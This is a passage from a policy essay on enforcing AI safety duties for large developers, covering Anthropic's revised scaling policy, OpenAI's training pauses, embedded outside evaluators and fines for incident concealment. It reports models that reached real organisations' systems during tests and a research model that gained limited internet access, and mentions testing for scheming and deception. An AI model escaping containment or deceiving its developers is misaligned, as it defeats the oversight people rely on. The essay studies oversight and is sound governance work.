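Stelling and her colleagues suggest that the gap in governance is a problem of adoption, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. In risk analysis, by contrast, the methods may not exist yet. This suggests that large developers lack reasons to meet some duties and the capacity to meet others.

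These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company may promise little because detailed promises expose it to lawsuits, and a company that builds weaker models may promise a lot because it does not expect to have to follow through. The Abu Dhabi company G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind, but the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework.

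The latest grades are no better. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with seven outside experts as judges. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four did worse and one, Meta, did better. The institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI and relied mainly on public information, so the exact grades deserve less weight than its findings that companies rarely express their risk thresholds as numbers and that four of the leaders had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

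### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards for models that reached a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide those safeguards in time. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause even if competitors did not.

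Some of the company's reasons concern capacity. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. It also cited a study in which the research institute RAND judged the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

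Competition is another reason, and it is unrelated to skill. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that stops alone takes the whole loss, and much of the danger remains if its rivals carry on. A rule that binds every competitor solves this problem only once the companies believe that it binds. During a penalty-free period, each company still has to wonder whether the others will comply.

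The old policy helped build safety capacity without any threat of fines. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on the full set of stricter safeguards, at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. But the policy's promise did not hold when keeping it seemed likely to become much more expensive.

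Anthropic's new policy sets public goals on which the company will grade itself, and requires a risk report every three to six months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. Anthropic explained itself at length, whereas Stelling and her colleagues found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and Google DeepMind had loosened several commitments, both without clear justification.

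### Incidents, pauses and departures

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Isolating a program under test is an old problem in computer security, so the companies can't easily claim they didn't know about it, though the models' behaviour was new. The disclosures count in the companies' favour, as do the steps that followed, at least at OpenAI.

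On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its development for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its own framework required a pause if a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident, along with preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level. OpenAI therefore kept a voluntary promise for the two weeks of the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes another measure that is hard to dismiss as show, because the monitoring uses computing power, which developers want more of than anything else.

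Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Two leading companies had reached opposite conclusions from their own evidence in the same month, and outsiders had little means of telling which was right. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither company was stopping and OpenAI was rewriting the framework that had required the pause.

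The August measures were not enough. A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had these controls in place by mid-November. That speed suggests it already had the skill and lacked a pressing reason to act, though engineers may also have needed the incidents to learn what to fix.

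OpenAI also began to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is candid but leaves the company to judge its own progress.

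The departures of safety staff suggest the opposite. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the company's more cautious tone in September to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rivals. Resignations are hard to weigh as evidence. Employees know things that outsiders don't, but those who leave in protest are not a random sample, and those who stay may be satisfied or just keeping quiet. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, so a regulator is likely to hear mainly from people who have already quit.

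### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI's models, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has a commercial interest here, since it sells expertise in testing models for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, but the argument about timing is sound.

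In September 2026 several companies promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that six METR staff would have this access, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four groups and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans for one team of six to spend four months inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes plans for another team to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of deception and similar behaviour.

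Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The companies also choose the evaluators and agree on the scope of their work, the same weakness seen with the polluting plants in Gujarat. The deal partly offsets this by allowing Apollo Research to tell the public under what conditions it worked and what it could not examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence decisions.

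The pilots show that outsiders can work with secret material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February risk report. For that review, METR used five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of the company's internal review, and its answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Four arguments for a gentle start

Anthropic's trouble with biological tests is the strongest reason to hold back fines, since a regulator can't fairly punish a company for crossing a threshold that nobody can locate. But companies can still take precautions when they are uncertain. Anthropic says it applied its stricter safeguards in ambiguous cases, and OpenAI paused on preliminary evidence. A regulator could likewise expect a company to act when it cannot rule out a danger, and reserve fines for companies that do nothing or misreport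 their results.

A related complaint is that standards are missing, so developers of the most capable models have no agreed tests to follow. As with Europe's high-risk rules, this complaint is weak for governance, because the gap between 20 and 75 percent consists of practices that at least one developer has already written down.

Regulators also have to learn, but they do so by inspecting companies, which the European Commission had no power to do during its penalty-free year. The AI Office would have learned more from a year of full access without fines, though it would still have needed the power to fine companies that refused entry or misled its inspectors.

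The argument that early fines discourage disclosure is the one behind the aviation regulator's approach, and it follows the same arithmetic as EPA's Audit Policy. In an invented example, suppose a model breaks into an outside system, the fine for the lapse is $10 million, and the regulator has a 20 percent chance of finding out by itself. Reporting the incident costs the company $10 million and keeping quiet costs it only $2 million on average, so it keeps quiet. If hiding an incident carries a further fine of $50 million, silence costs

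0.2 × (10 + 50) = $12 million

and the company reports. A regulator that also waives the first fine for prompt reports makes the choice easier still. So the danger of discouraging disclosure is a reason to be lenient about the incident and strict about concealment. A blanket penalty-free period gets this wrong, because it reduces the cost of silence to nothing while a report still costs the company some of its reputation.

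### Which duties can carry fines from the first day

The same reasoning suggests staggering the start dates of large developers' duties. Nobody has tested this approach on AI developers. It is based on evidence from other industries and on what these companies already do.

| Duty | When fines start | What large developers do now |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | First day | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed some |
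| Preserve records | First day | Anthropic aims to build central records of critical work |
| Admit outside evaluators | First day | Anthropic and OpenAI have started |
| Protect whistleblowers | First day | Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies |
| Set numerical risk thresholds | A fixed date, about a year later | Most thresholds are verbal |
| Pass standardised tests | Once separate laboratories get matching results, with a fixed latest date | Each company mostly runs its own |

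Incident reporting needs a definition of "serious", and companies will dispute the edge cases. The regulator can start with a broad definition that brings in too many reports, then narrow it later.

A developer may need a year to build a complete archive of everything it does, but it can stop deleting existing logs immediately. In July 2026, METR set out what an outside investigation of a model's misbehaviour should answer and what access it might need. Without logs, the investigators would have little to work from. The archive should also include old versions of the company's rules. Anthropic issued three further versions of its policy between the start of April and the end of May 2026, so a regulator that enforces a company's framework has to know which version applied on the day in question.

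Giving evaluators access raises legitimate concerns about trade secrets and security, but secure rooms, background checks and narrow redactions can mostly address them. Whistleblower protection is the cheapest of the four duties and makes the others more effective. If staff can speak safely and the chance of discovery in the example doubles to 40 percent, a $20 million fine for concealment deters it as well as the $50 million fine did, since 0.4 × (10 + 20) and 0.2 × (10 + 50) both equal 12. The protection must also cover contracts that restrict what staff can say. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

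### Ending the period for the rest

A penalty-free period is easier to justify for numerical thresholds and standardised tests, because part of the problem there is missing science. It should suspend only fines. Each developer should still have to publish its best numerical estimate and the reasoning behind it, and evaluators should be free to examine both.

Noisy tests may also justify less leniency than companies expect. Suppose the limit on some dangerous ability is a score of 50, and the same model's score varies by up to 15 points depending on which laboratory runs the test. A model that scores 58 might not be over the limit, but one that scores 70 is, so the regulator could fine developers in clear cases from the start and narrow the margin for error as the tests improve.

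The end of the penalty-free period must not depend only on finishing a standard that companies help to write, because they could delay it. A fixed latest end date removes much of the advantage of working slowly. A default rule removes more of it by requiring developers to pass tests chosen by the regulator's evaluators if no standard exists by that date. Most companies would then rather help to finish the standard. The period should also end immediately for any developer that hides a result or ignores a threshold it set itself.

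### What could stand in for a trial

A trial like the one for small developers would not work here. Suppose a regulator gave six large developers a penalty-free period and six others none, and a year later five of the first group and one of the second met the duty. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time. The companies also copy one another, so the second group would not be a clean comparison.

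A regulator can get a larger sample by studying claims instead of companies. If twelve developers each make 20 checkable claims about their safeguards, evaluators could draw 48 of the 240 at random and test them without warning. If 12 turned out false, the regulator could estimate that a quarter of all the claims were false, give or take 11 percentage points. It could repeat the exercise after fines begin.

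If fines start for one duty and not for another, comparing the same company's progress on both also shows whether the fines mattered, although some duties are easier than others. The dates on company documents already give a hint. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, the month before California's law took effect. OpenAI (2026) published one in May, about two months before the Commission could fine anyone, explaining how its practices match the Californian and European requirements. The companies seem to have timed this paperwork to the deadlines.

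Choices that require a developer to give something up are better evidence than documents, and a regulator can record them. It can record how long a developer paused, how much computing power it gave to monitoring, and whether it let an evaluator return after a critical report. It can also record who reported each incident first. If customers, journalists or victims repeatedly report incidents before the companies do, the companies are either not looking for them or not disclosing them, and an evaluator with access to the logs can find out which.
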